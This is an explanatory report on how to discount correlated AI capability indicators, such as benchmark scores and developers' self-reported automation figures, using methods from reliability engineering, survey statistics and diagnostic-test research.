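# Statistical Discounting of Redundancy among Correlated AI Indicators

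## What redundant indicators are and why they get too much credit

Statistical discounting of redundancy means giving several related pieces of evidence less weight than the same number of unrelated pieces. Three fields developed the main methods for different problems. Reliability engineers needed to know how often a backup pump fails along with the main pump. Survey statisticians needed to account for interviewing neighbours, who resemble each other more than strangers do. Researchers who pool published results needed to account for studies that share data or authors.

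AI indicators raise the same difficulty. An AI indicator is a measurement that people check regularly and use as evidence about what AI systems can do or the risks they pose, such as a score on a programming test or a company's figure for the share of its code that AI writes. When six indicators agree but a single fault could have distorted them all, counting them as six pieces of evidence gives them too much credit. Sometimes their agreement is worth little more than one indicator alone.

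People watch indicators mostly for early warning. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*, an essay from a career-advice nonprofit, argues for a set of leading indicators that could warn people of explosive growth before it begins. No single measurement seems able to provide that warning. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop about the automation of AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found high-fidelity indicators so scarce that they proposed several categories as "distinct vantage points". Benchmarks, standard tests with fixed tasks and scoring, may show changes early but do not reproduce working conditions. Figures from inside AI companies reflect real use but may lag behind events, and companies have some reason to share them selectively. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose fourteen metrics and recommend reading them together,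 since "different metrics can compensate for each other's weaknesses". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* applies this idea by summarizing twelve indicators of economic transformation.

Combining indicators is justified only to the extent that their weaknesses differ, and often they do not. Chan and colleagues themselves note that trials comparing AI systems with human teams on evaluation tasks inherit many of the evaluations' limitations. Lee (2026) argues more broadly in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most AI benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, while much human work has none of these properties. Adding another benchmark of this kind does not narrow that gap.

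Indicators that cover only released models share another weakness, which is that they could all miss an acceleration visible in a developer's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, drew on internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building their own successors), the blogger thezvi reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue for one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace.

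An indicator that is built differently can avoid one shared fault but still have another. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers compare perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a collection its developer kept out of training. Perplexity involves no tidy tasks, so Lee's complaint does not apply to it. But the developer still takes the measurement and decides whether to publish it.

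### Misses, false alarms and dependence

Suppose that an indicator for a yes-or-no condition gives an alarm when its reading passes a level that its users fixed in advance. A miss occurs when the condition holds but the indicator gives no alarm. A false alarm occurs when the indicator gives an alarm but the condition does not hold. Real misses are hard to establish because someone has to find out later, by other means, that the condition held. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a possible miss. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 carried a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible, though not established, that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

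Two events are independent when learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The chance that both happen is then the product of their separate chances. Useful indicators are never independent in this sense, since they should all respond to the same condition. Multiplying their evidence requires conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the condition holds, one indicator's reading gives no further information about another's. Two thermometers in a garden rise and fall together because both respond to the temperature. If both hang in the sun, they lose conditional independence, because at any given true temperature, if one reads too high, the other is more likely to read too high as well.

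Variance measures how spread out a quantity is, as the average squared distance from its mean. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no such relation. The error correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between two indicators' errors, which are the gaps between their readings and the true values. It uses errors rather than scores because scores may rise together merely because AI is improving.

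The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours a condition. It is the probability of the observation if the condition holds, divided by its probability if the condition does not hold. It acts on odds, which are a probability divided by its complement, so that 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

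The prior is the belief before the evidence, and the posterior is the belief after it. We can multiply the likelihood ratios of several observations if the observations are conditionally independent both when the condition holds and when it does not.

### The example portfolio

An invented portfolio puts numbers on these ideas. The condition is "AI can carry out research projects alone", and six indicators bear on it.

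| Indicator | Group | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Software-task time horizon | Test-based | Length of programming task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time |
| Coding benchmark | Test-based | Share of software problems that a model fixes |
| Mathematics benchmark | Test-based | Share of hard problems that a model solves |
| Composite index | Test-based | One score from many tests, including the coding and mathematics benchmarks |
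| Share of code written by AI | Self-reported | Fraction of a developer's new code that its AI wrote |
| Share of research led by AI | Self-reported | Fraction of a developer's research work in which AI does most of the task and a human supervises |

All six resemble existing measurements. METR publishes time horizons, which Lee notes can have wide margins of error. The estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes SWE-bench, a coding benchmark in which a model receives a real codebase and bug report and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. It also gives a figure for the share of code written by Claude, which was more than 80% as of May 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, adds a figure for research.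 According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The portfolio rests on these assumptions:

- Each indicator misses with probability 0.2.
- An alarm from any one indicator has a likelihood ratio of 3. Since an indicator sounds with probability 0.8 when the condition holds, it must sound falsely with probability 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27, when the condition does not hold.
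- The error correlation is 0.6 between any two test-based indicators and between the two self-reported ones.
- The error correlation is 0.2 between a test-based and a self-reported indicator.

Six indicators form 15 pairs, seven within a group and eight between groups. The mean error correlation is therefore (7 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.2) / 15, or about 0.39. The inputs are not based on measurements, and every result for the portfolio is this report's own calculation from them.

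There are reasons for the pattern of the correlations, though not for their sizes. The test-based indicators share a style of task and often a way of running the model, and the composite index overlaps with two of its neighbours by construction. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper from management science, treats this kind of dependence, with experts who agree or disagree partly because of information they share. The two self-reported figures depend on one company's counting rules and its choice to publish. They may also share a judge, since Anthropic has a Claude model decide whether coding sessions succeeded. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A weaker link connects the groups, because developers also publish many benchmark results and, as Chan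 and colleagues warn, could leave out the weak ones.

### The naive calculation

If all six indicators sound and an observer with a 10% prior treats them as conditionally independent, each alarm triples the observer's odds. Together they multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, from 1:9 to 81:1. The observer's belief rises from 10% to about 99%.

Quiet indicators are just as persuasive under this calculation. The likelihood ratio of one quiet indicator is 0.2 / 0.73, or about 0.27. Six of them together cut the odds that AI can carry out research projects alone by a factor of about 2,400, which leaves the observer with a belief of about 0.005%. The chance that all six stay quiet even though the condition holds (a joint miss) comes out at 0.2⁶, which is about 0.006%, or one case in 15,625.

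At the other extreme, five of the indicators might repeat the sixth, including its errors, so the observer would have only one piece of evidence.

| Own arithmetic from the portfolio's assumptions | Six independent indicators | Six copies of one indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after six alarms, from a 10% prior | 98.8% | 25% |
| Belief after six silences, from a 10% prior | 0.005% | 2.9% |
| Chance of a joint miss | 0.0064% | 20% |
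| Variance of the average reading, relative to a single reading | 1/6 | 1 |

The chance of a joint miss differs between the columns by a factor of more than 3,000. The right-hand column clearly doesn't describe real indicators, but the left-hand column, which people use when they only count agreeing indicators, is no more trustworthy.

### Three questions that a discount may answer

"How much less are these indicators worth?" has no single answer, because the indicators can serve three purposes.

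When the readings are put on a common scale and averaged, the precision of the average depends on its variance, not on the alarm thresholds. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analyzed sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. Under positive dependence, the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low", and they hold no matter how many sources are added. A long list of similar benchmarks may therefore add very little information.

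Someone who relies on the portfolio as a warning system wants to know how likely a joint miss is, the extreme case in which the condition holds but none of the six indicators detects it. Correlations between pairs of errors do not by themselves determine how often all six indicators fail at once, so a discount that is right for an average may be badly wrong for a joint miss.

The third use is to revise a belief. How far agreement should move the belief depends on misses and false alarms together. Suppose that the six indicators miss independently but that all their false alarms come from one cause, say test answers that leaked into training data and a developer eager to publish the results. If the condition holds, all six give an alarm with probability 0.8⁶, or 0.26. If it does not hold, all six give an alarm with probability 0.27. The likelihood ratio of unanimous alarm is then about 0.98,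 so six alarms should leave the belief almost unchanged (own arithmetic). In this extreme case, five alarms out of six would prove that the condition holds, since the shared cause always triggers all six indicators or none. The range from 25% to 99% in the table therefore contains the right answer only if the errors depend on each other in much the same way whether the condition holds or not. If they do, a discounted likelihood ratio falls somewhere between 3 and 729.

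### Acting on any one alarm or on a majority

The effect of a joint miss depends on the rule people use to decide when to respond. Under an any-one rule, they respond as soon as one indicator sounds, so the system fails only if all six miss. Under a majority rule, they wait for at least four of the six, so three misses are enough for it to fail.

If the indicators were independent, the any-one rule would miss the condition 0.006% of the time and the majority rule 9.9% of the time. But the any-one rule would also raise more false alarms. When the condition does not hold, at least one of the six indicators would sound with probability 84%, and four or more would sound with probability 4.7% (own arithmetic). Frequent false alarms are tolerable when the response is minor, such as a closer look at the model, but probably not when the response is to halt a training run for months.

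Dependence affects the two rules differently. With six copies of one indicator, both rules miss 20% of the time and raise a false alarm 27% of the time. The any-one rule then raises far fewer false alarms than with independent indicators but loses nearly all its protection against misses, while the majority rule gets worse on both measures. The majority rule has another weakness in the example portfolio that is not apparent from the mean correlation of 0.39. Four of the six indicators are test-based, so a single fault in the testing can create or prevent a majority, whatever the two self-reported indicators show.

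## Correlated scores and correlated errors

Benchmarks should be discounted for redundancy only to the extent that they share errors. AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, but this correlation does not by itself justify a discount, because two good benchmarks will correlate if both measure the same thing accurately.

1. A score is the truth plus an error.
2. Averaging several scores improves on a single score only because their errors partly cancel.
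3. Errors cancel less when they are correlated.
4. Therefore the credit for extra indicators should fall with the correlation between their errors, whatever the correlation between their scores.

Premise 1 is mostly a matter of definition, but applying it requires specifying which truth we mean. Skill at competition mathematics is part of the truth when the question is about mathematics, but some of that skill is error when the question is whether AI can carry out research projects alone, because it raises the score without making the model a better researcher. Premise 2 holds because the truth is the same in every score, so averaging does not change it. Premise 3 is arithmetic, and the effective-size formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), expresses it by converting n indicators with error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones.

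Suppose that the truth varies across AI models with variance 4, and that each of six indicators adds an independent error with variance 1. Each score then has variance 5. Any two scores share only the truth, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Putting 0.8 into the formula gives 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8), which counts the six indicators as 1.2. The correct input is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 because they are independent, so the six should count as 6. The mistake gets worse with more precise indicators. If the error variance fell to 0.25, the scores would correlate at 0.94 and the same calculation would count the six as 1.05 (own arithmetic).

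A score that can be predicted from the others can still add information about the true value. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) starts from an 84 × 133 table of public benchmark scores, finds that two underlying patterns account for most of the variation, and recovers much of a model's scorecard from a few tests. This is useful for filling in a missing score, but estimating the true value is a different problem. In the example, an observer who knows only that the true value has variance 4 is left with a variance of 0.8 after one reading and 0.16 after six with independent errors. If the errors correlated at 0.8, six readings would leave 0.69 (own arithmetic). Later readings help less than the first because the first has already removed most of the uncertainty, but they still help a good deal when their errors are independent.

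### A shared bias that no correlation reveals

Now suppose that all six indicators also read 2 points too high for every model. Adding a constant doesn't change the variances or covariances, so the scores still correlate at 0.8. The mean squared error is now 5 for one indicator, 4.17 for the average of six and 4 for the average of infinitely many (own arithmetic), because averaging reduces the random error but not the shared 2-point error.

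The tidy tasks that Lee criticizes could have this effect. If they overstate every model's ability at ordinary work by about the same amount, no comparison among such benchmarks would reveal the overstatement.

The error correlation captures this case only if we calculate it over the range of values the observer thinks the bias could take. If we calculate it across models, it misses the bias too, because something that never varies cannot correlate with anything. Suppose the observer thinks a bias of about 2 points either way is likely, so that their uncertainty about it has mean 0 and variance 4. Two indicators' errors then have covariance 4 and variance 5, so they correlate at 0.8, and the six indicators count as only 1.2 independent ones (own arithmetic). For an observer who can rule out a shared bias, the same table of scores counts as six. The example portfolio's error correlations of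 0.6 and 0.2 also have to cover this kind of uncertainty, which is why no leaderboard could supply them.

### The identification problem

Epoch AI compared benchmarks in its public database by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. The median was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for pairs from the same category. One paragraph on Epoch's page reverses the last two figures, but the page's summary and Epoch AI's post *benchmark scores are well correlated* both give the higher figure for benchmarks in the same category. The page also gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, while the post gives 15.

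How much of that 0.73 is capability? Write τ² for the variance of the truth and σ² for the variance of each error. Two scores then correlate at

(τ² + ρσ²) / (τ² + σ²)

The data determine this fraction, but many combinations of truth and shared error can produce the same value. The table treats 0.73 as an ordinary correlation that holds for every pair of six indicators.

| Share of score variance that is truth | Error correlation ρ | Independent indicators that the six are worth (own arithmetic) |
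|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 0% | 0.73 | 1.3 |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Different explanations predict the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which is right. Without an outside measure of the truth, we cannot tell whether a common factor in the scores is capability, shared error or a mixture. The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is ambiguous for the same reason. The extra similarity among mathematics benchmarks could come from mathematical skill or from the way people write and mark mathematics tests.

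Studies that find a common factor usually call it capability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed ten benchmarks over 156 language models, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and took this as strong evidence of a "general capability" factor. The factor does exist, but calling it capability is an interpretation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is more careful. It describes two possible worlds that would produce roughly the same scores: a "deep" world, in which a single ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate but developers improve all of them at once because customers want them all.

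In the contingent world, good results on the example portfolio's four tests show that developers trained for those four kinds of task, and are weak evidence about research work that nobody trained for. The common factor would then be both real skill at the tests and a shared error about the condition of interest. Epoch's article finds slight support for this world in a second, much weaker pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do relatively well at tasks that require acting on a computer and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics, which seems to match the company's priorities.

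Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a reference test (a "gold standard") that settles who is ill. They often use latent class models, which infer each patient's hidden disease status from the pattern of test results. According to *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, early studies assumed that tests correlate only because of the true disease status. If the tests also share errors, that assumption can bias the estimates of their accuracy.

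Allowing for shared errors is difficult because it adds unknowns to the model. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight possible patterns of results, which gives seven free proportions. A model with independent errors has seven unknowns: the share of patients who are ill and two error rates for each test. Letting one pair of tests depend on each other, among the ill and among the healthy, adds two more, and seven proportions are too few to estimate nine unknowns (own arithmetic). Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that once they added terms for dependence between veterinary tests, the data no longer contained enough information for a unique estimate.

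Six tests give 63 free proportions, more than the 43 unknowns of a model with a dependence term for every pair. But a model that allows any form of dependence among the six has 127 unknowns (own arithmetic), so the analyst still has to assume something about the errors that the data cannot confirm. The analyst also needs many separate cases, which AI models do not readily provide. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, point out that many entries on a public leaderboard are modified copies or mergers of a small number of base models.

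Their study also has some of the better evidence that benchmarks share more than capability. They fitted six statistical structures to more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. One structure included a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark. Under every structure, some pairs of questions remained correlated. The flexible structures also fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so benchmark labels explain only part of the leftover correlation. Hardy and colleagues attribute it partly to shared artifacts of evaluation and partly to overlapping abilities. They do not say how much is due to each, and they could not determine this from correlations alone.

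### The choice of models changes the correlation

Epoch AI warns that its figures for some pairs of benchmarks are based on as few as five shared models, which are not a random selection. It also warns that capability rises with release date and training compute, so scores on a benchmark that covers a long period will correlate with scores on almost any other. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, whereas Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in the collection, covers only models released since December 2024.

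The formula explains the second warning. The variance of the truth depends on which models are compared, not on the indicators. If it is 4 in a wide group of models and 0.25 among close rivals, indicators with the same independent errors correlate at 0.8 in the wide group and at 0.2 among the close rivals. Someone who mistook these figures for error correlations would count the same six indicators as 1.2 independent ones in the wide group and 3 among the close rivals (own arithmetic).

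A preprint of March 2026 shows how far the choice of models can matter. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ranked freely downloadable models by six benchmarks. They asked how many independent directions the six scores contain and answered with the participation ratio. To calculate it, one first finds the principal components of the scores, which are uncorrelated weighted sums chosen so that the first captures as much variance as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. If λ₁ to λ₆ are the variances of the six components, then

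participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ₆)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₆²)

The ratio is 6 when all the components have equal variance and 1 when one component has all the variance. It was about 1.7 for the leaderboard's 4,576 models and ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 across subgroups. If all six scores had equal variance and every pair were equally correlated, a ratio of 1.7 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.71 (own arithmetic), close to Epoch's median for a different set of benchmarks.

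Sha and Zhao divide 1.7 by 6 and conclude that only 28% of the reported scores carry independent information. This is a reasonable description of how many ways the models differ, but it would be wrong to use it as a discount on evidence. The six indicators with independent errors and score correlations of 0.8 have a participation ratio of 1.43, yet they still count as six independent measurements when estimating the truth. The ratio also ignores the sign of a correlation. For two scores with equal variance and correlation r, it is 2 / (1 + r²), which is the same for −0.64 as for +0.64 (own arithmetic). But errors with a negative correlation cancel better than independent ones. Sha and Zhao offer the ratio as a screening tool and acknowledge that two highly correlated items may test different abilities that current models happen to have together.

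Their most striking result concerns two of the six benchmarks, MATH, which consists of mathematics problems, and MuSR, which tests looser, multi-step reasoning. Scores on the two correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 models with public scores for every subtask. The preprint's introduction attributes this difference to model size, but size cannot fully explain it. After the researchers controlled for size, the correlation was +0.32 across all models and still −0.625 in the subset. They suggest that the selection of the subset or differences in training may also contribute. The simplest statistical model, one truth with independent errors, can never produce a negative correlation, so it clearly fails in this subset. The preprint needs independent checking, since some entries in its reference list still have placeholder numbers, but it gives a good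 reason not to assume that a benchmark correlation found in one group of models holds in another.

Removing an error can even raise the correlation between scores. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same additional training for a benchmark before testing it, so that no model had an advantage from earlier practice. The benchmarks then agreed more closely on which models were best, and the table of scores nearly had a single underlying pattern. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reached a similar result for two mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs no training data. If uneven practice is an error, both experiments improved the indicators, but a discount based on score correlations would have discounted them more. However, extra training also changes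 what the benchmarks measure, from what a model can do now to what it could do after preparation.

Training on the kinds of tasks in the tests can also raise the correlation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers trained it more on the kind of task in the test. If a developer does this for many benchmarks, its models' scores will rise on all of them, creating a common factor that looks just like capability.

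### Does removing the trend help?

If the problem comes from the general advance of AI, analysts could remove that advance and correlate what is left. They could correlate changes in scores from one date to the next, or residuals, which are the differences between actual scores and those predicted from a model's size or release date.

Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), tests the first approach. Across 4,395 models, the average rank correlation between scores on 19 subtasks of one reasoning benchmark was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each subtask to predict the score from the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The residuals correlated at 0.48 on average. In a standard factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared, and Kearns thinks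 this factor was largely a stand-in for model size.

Two quantities that both grow with size will correlate even if they have nothing else in common, and using residuals removes that part of the correlation. But the remaining 0.48 is not an error correlation. Size explained only between 12% and 52% of the variance in each subtask, so the residuals can still reflect differences in capability that come from better data or training methods.

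The identification problem remains even after removing size. Suppose each score has variance 5, of which 3 comes from capability that follows size, 1 from something else that all the indicators share, and 1 from error specific to that indicator. The raw scores then correlate at 0.8, and the residuals after removing size correlate at 0.5. If the shared remainder is capability, the errors are independent and six indicators count as six independent ones. If it is error, the errors correlate at 0.5 and the six count as only 1.7 (own arithmetic). The raw scores and residuals are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case holds.

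Residuals can also hide a shared error. For instance, if larger models have memorized more test questions, all their scores will be too high, with the largest models' scores inflated the most. Removing the effect of size then removes this inflation along with the size-related differences in capability, so the residuals make the indicators look more accurate than they are.

Subtracting one reading from another removes any constant bias, so such a bias does not matter to someone who wants to know only whether progress has sped up. An alarm that depends on the level of a reading is still wrong by the full amount of the bias, and a bias that grows between the two dates looks like progress. The correlation between changes also does not show how correlated the errors are. If the truth changes with variance 0.5 and every reading has a fresh, independent error of variance 1, the changes in two indicators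 correlate at 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.2 (own arithmetic), even though the error correlation is 0.

All these cases lack information from outside the scores. A human baseline supplies a little. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds human results to the framework behind Epoch's capability index because the index's scores have no real-world anchor. This makes a score easier to interpret, but it does not show that people and AI models with equal test scores would do equally well at research. Testers can also get outside information by planting errors, since they then know what the errors are.

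It is often easier to find out how the instruments work. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says medical researchers should ideally decide in advance which tests depend on each other, for example by asking whether two of them measure the same substance in the blood. Similarly, we can find out whether two AI benchmarks contain the same problems, whether the same software ran them and whether one company chose which results to publish, all without knowing how capable the models really are.

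## The beta factor and other models of common-cause failure

Nuclear plants often have two pumps for one job, so that cooling water keeps flowing if one fails. If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if the same technician has set both pumps wrongly, neither will start. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning two or more components fail because of a shared cause.

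Analysts began to quantify common-cause failures in the mid-1970s. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) assessed accident risks at American commercial reactors and included an appendix on common-cause failures. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, found that such failures could make a redundant system orders of magnitude more likely to fail than chance failures alone would. Watson and Edwards (1979) studied common-cause failures in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries, and produced a general definition and a classification scheme.

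The simplest model also dates from 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, credit K. N. Fleming with introducing the beta factor that year and call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It splits a component's failure rate λ, the number of failures per hour, into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The beta-factor model splits a component's failure rate λ into (1 − β)λ, for failures that affect that component alone, and βλ, for failures from a cause that affects the whole group. If one of a pump's ten failures came from a fault that stopped every pump, the estimate of β is 0.1.

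Some linked failures do not belong in β. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* leaves out cases in which one component's failure causes another's, because analysts can usually model those links directly. In the example portfolio, the composite index includes the coding benchmark's score, so a fault in the benchmark passes straight into the index. To avoid counting the same fault twice, an analyst should model that link separately, along with any other shared fault they can name and estimate, and use β for the remaining causes.

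### Two channels with numbers

Suppose that a safety system has two identical channels, each of which can do the job alone. A failure stays hidden until the next test, and tests take place every τ hours. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that neither channel works when needed:

probability of failure ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The fractions come from averaging over the time between tests. The chance of a hidden failure grows roughly in proportion to the time since the last test, so its average is half its final value. The chance of two independent failures grows roughly with the square of that time, so its average is a third of its final value.

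The table uses a failure rate of 5 per million hours and yearly tests, as in one of Rausand and Lundteigen's examples, with an assumed β of 0.10. With a third channel, the independent part becomes [(1 − β)λτ]³ / 4.

| Own arithmetic | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent part | 0.052% | 0.0015% |
| Common part | 0.219% | 0.219% |
| Total | 0.271% | 0.221% |
| Total if β were 0 | 0.064% | 0.0021% |

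Only a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, yet with two channels these account for 81% of the system's failures. Two independent failures require two unlikely events, so their probability is proportional to (λτ)², whereas a common failure requires only one. For the same reason, more reliable components increase the common share. If the failure rate fell to a tenth and β stayed the same, the independent part would fall by a factor of 100 and the common part by a factor of 10, which would raise the common share to 98%.

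Adding a third channel would make the system about 30 times less likely to fail if the channels failed independently, but with β at 0.10 it lowers the probability of failure by only 19%.

### The same model for indicators

A pump runs or is on standby for thousands of hours, so a failure rate suits it. For an AI indicator, we need the probability of a miss given that the condition holds, which the common-shock model provides. With probability γ, a shock makes every indicator miss. For instance, a developer might keep its strongest model and all figures about it private, causing all six indicators in the portfolio to miss. Without a shock, each indicator misses independently with probability q.

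An indicator's total miss probability is then p = γ + (1 − γ)q. Because β is the share of an indicator's misses that come from the shock, γ = βp, and therefore

q = (p − γ) / (1 − γ)

All n indicators miss either because the shock occurs or because they all happen to miss without it:

joint miss = γ + (1 − γ)qⁿ

Every indicator in the example portfolio has p = 0.2. With β = 0.10, γ is 0.02 and q is 0.18 / 0.98, or about 0.184. The chance that six indicators all miss by coincidence is about 0.004%, so the probability of a joint miss is almost exactly γ.

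| β (own arithmetic, p = 0.2) | Shock probability γ | Joint miss, 2 indicators | Joint miss, 3 indicators | Joint miss, 6 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.10 | 2.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.44 | 8.8% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 8.8% |

As n grows, qⁿ approaches zero but γ stays constant, so adding indicators cannot bring the joint miss below γ if the same shock makes them miss too. A seventh indicator that the shock cannot affect, and that misses one time in five independently of the others, cuts the joint miss at β = 0.10 from 2.0% to 0.4% (own arithmetic). An observer with a limited budget should therefore prefer one indicator with a different weakness to many with the same one.

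The shock also makes silence weaker evidence that the condition is absent. Suppose that false alarms remain independent, so that all six indicators stay quiet 15.6% of the time when the condition does not hold. With β = 0.10, they all stay quiet 2.0% of the time when it does hold. Silence from all six then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.13 and lowers the observer's belief from 10% to 1.4%, compared with 0.005% in the naive calculation (own arithmetic). If false alarms also have shared causes, they require a separate β, because the causes that silence indicators may be unrelated to those that set them off.

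The shock reduces protection less when people wait for a majority of alarms than when they act on any one, mainly because the majority rule protects less to begin with. At β = 0.10, the any-one rule misses the condition 2.0% of the time, up from 0.006% under independence. The majority rule misses it about 10% of the time with or without the shock (own arithmetic).

### Converting β into a correlation

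β is easy to mistake for a correlation, since both lie between 0 and 1 in this model and both rise with dependence. To compare them, score a miss as 1 and an alarm as 0. Two indicators both miss with probability γ + (1 − γ)q². Subtracting p², the value under independence, gives their covariance:

γ + (1 − γ)q² − p² = γ(1 − γ)(1 − q)²

Each indicator has variance p(1 − p), and 1 − p = (1 − γ)(1 − q), because an alarm requires both that no shock occurs and that the indicator does not miss by itself. Dividing the covariance by the variance leaves

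ρ = (γ / p)(1 − q) = β(1 − q)

With p = 0.2, a β of 0.10 gives a ρ of about 0.08. Learning that one indicator missed raises the probability that another missed from 20% to 26.5%. ρ is this increase of 6.5 points divided by the largest possible increase, 80 points (own arithmetic).

For a pump that fails once in 1,000 attempts, q is tiny and the two numbers are practically equal. They separate as misses become common. Someone who has ρ and wants β can use

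β = ρ / [1 − p(1 − ρ)]

The portfolio's mean error correlation of 0.39 gives a β of 0.44, which is why the table includes that value. This step assumes that misses correlate as strongly as the errors in the underlying readings. They usually correlate less, because an alarm threshold reduces each reading to a yes or a no. The joint miss of 8.8% therefore depends on treating the two correlations as equal.

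### Shocks that disable only some components

The beta factor model assumes that all components are identical and that every shock disables all of them. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, plant records show that shared causes often leave some components working. In its guide, the agency describes the model's results as only slightly conservative (too pessimistic) for up to three or four redundant components in some cases, but generally conservative for larger numbers, such as the six in the portfolio.

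In W. E. Vesely's binomial failure rate model, the number of components that fail in a shock can vary. Each component fails with probability c, independently of the others. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, c is 0.2 and the system has three channels, so a shock disables all three in 0.8% of cases and at least two in 10.4%. The system fails with probability 0.037% if one working channel is enough and 0.65% if two must work. The beta factor cannot reproduce most of this difference, because its common term is the same however many channels have to work. If every failure from a shock in this example had disabled all three channels at once, the common-cause part of the failure probability when one channel is enough would have been 25 times as large (own arithmetic).

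The portfolio is just as sensitive to this assumption. Suppose β stays at 0.10, so that shocks cause a tenth of each indicator's misses, but shocks occur 4% of the time and make each indicator miss with probability 0.5. The joint miss probability then drops from 2.0% to 0.18% (own arithmetic). The floor on that probability also disappears, because each added indicator has some chance of working during a shock.

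That result may be too optimistic. According to the Commission's guide, Vesely's original model tended to underestimate how often large groups fail together, so the version it recommends adds "lethal" shocks, which disable every component and restore the floor. For indicators, a developer's silence about its best model would be close to a lethal shock, while an error in the testing software might affect only some of the benchmarks that run on it.

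Estimating c is hard because analysts would have to record every shock, including those that disabled nothing, and many shocks leave no trace. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood, 1980) shows that even single failures are difficult to classify. If a report attributes a valve failure to dirt, the failure may have been isolated, or it may have come from a shock that happened to disable only one valve. Atwood also describes a report in which 96 control rods failed to insert fully, possibly because oil had leaked past 96 independent piston seals. He did not believe in such a coincidence and assumed a common cause that the reporter had not recognized.

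Estimating shocks only from visible joint failures overstates the damage a typical shock does and understates how many shocks occur. Suppose three pumps have had ten multiple failures, nine that disabled two pumps and one that disabled all three. On average, these events disabled 70% of the pumps, but the list omits shocks that disabled one pump or none. Atwood's formula corrects for the omission and puts c at 25%, which implies about 64 shocks, of which 54 disabled fewer than two pumps (own arithmetic). An analyst who collects only the well-known episodes in which several benchmarks went wrong together would make the same mistake about shared faults.

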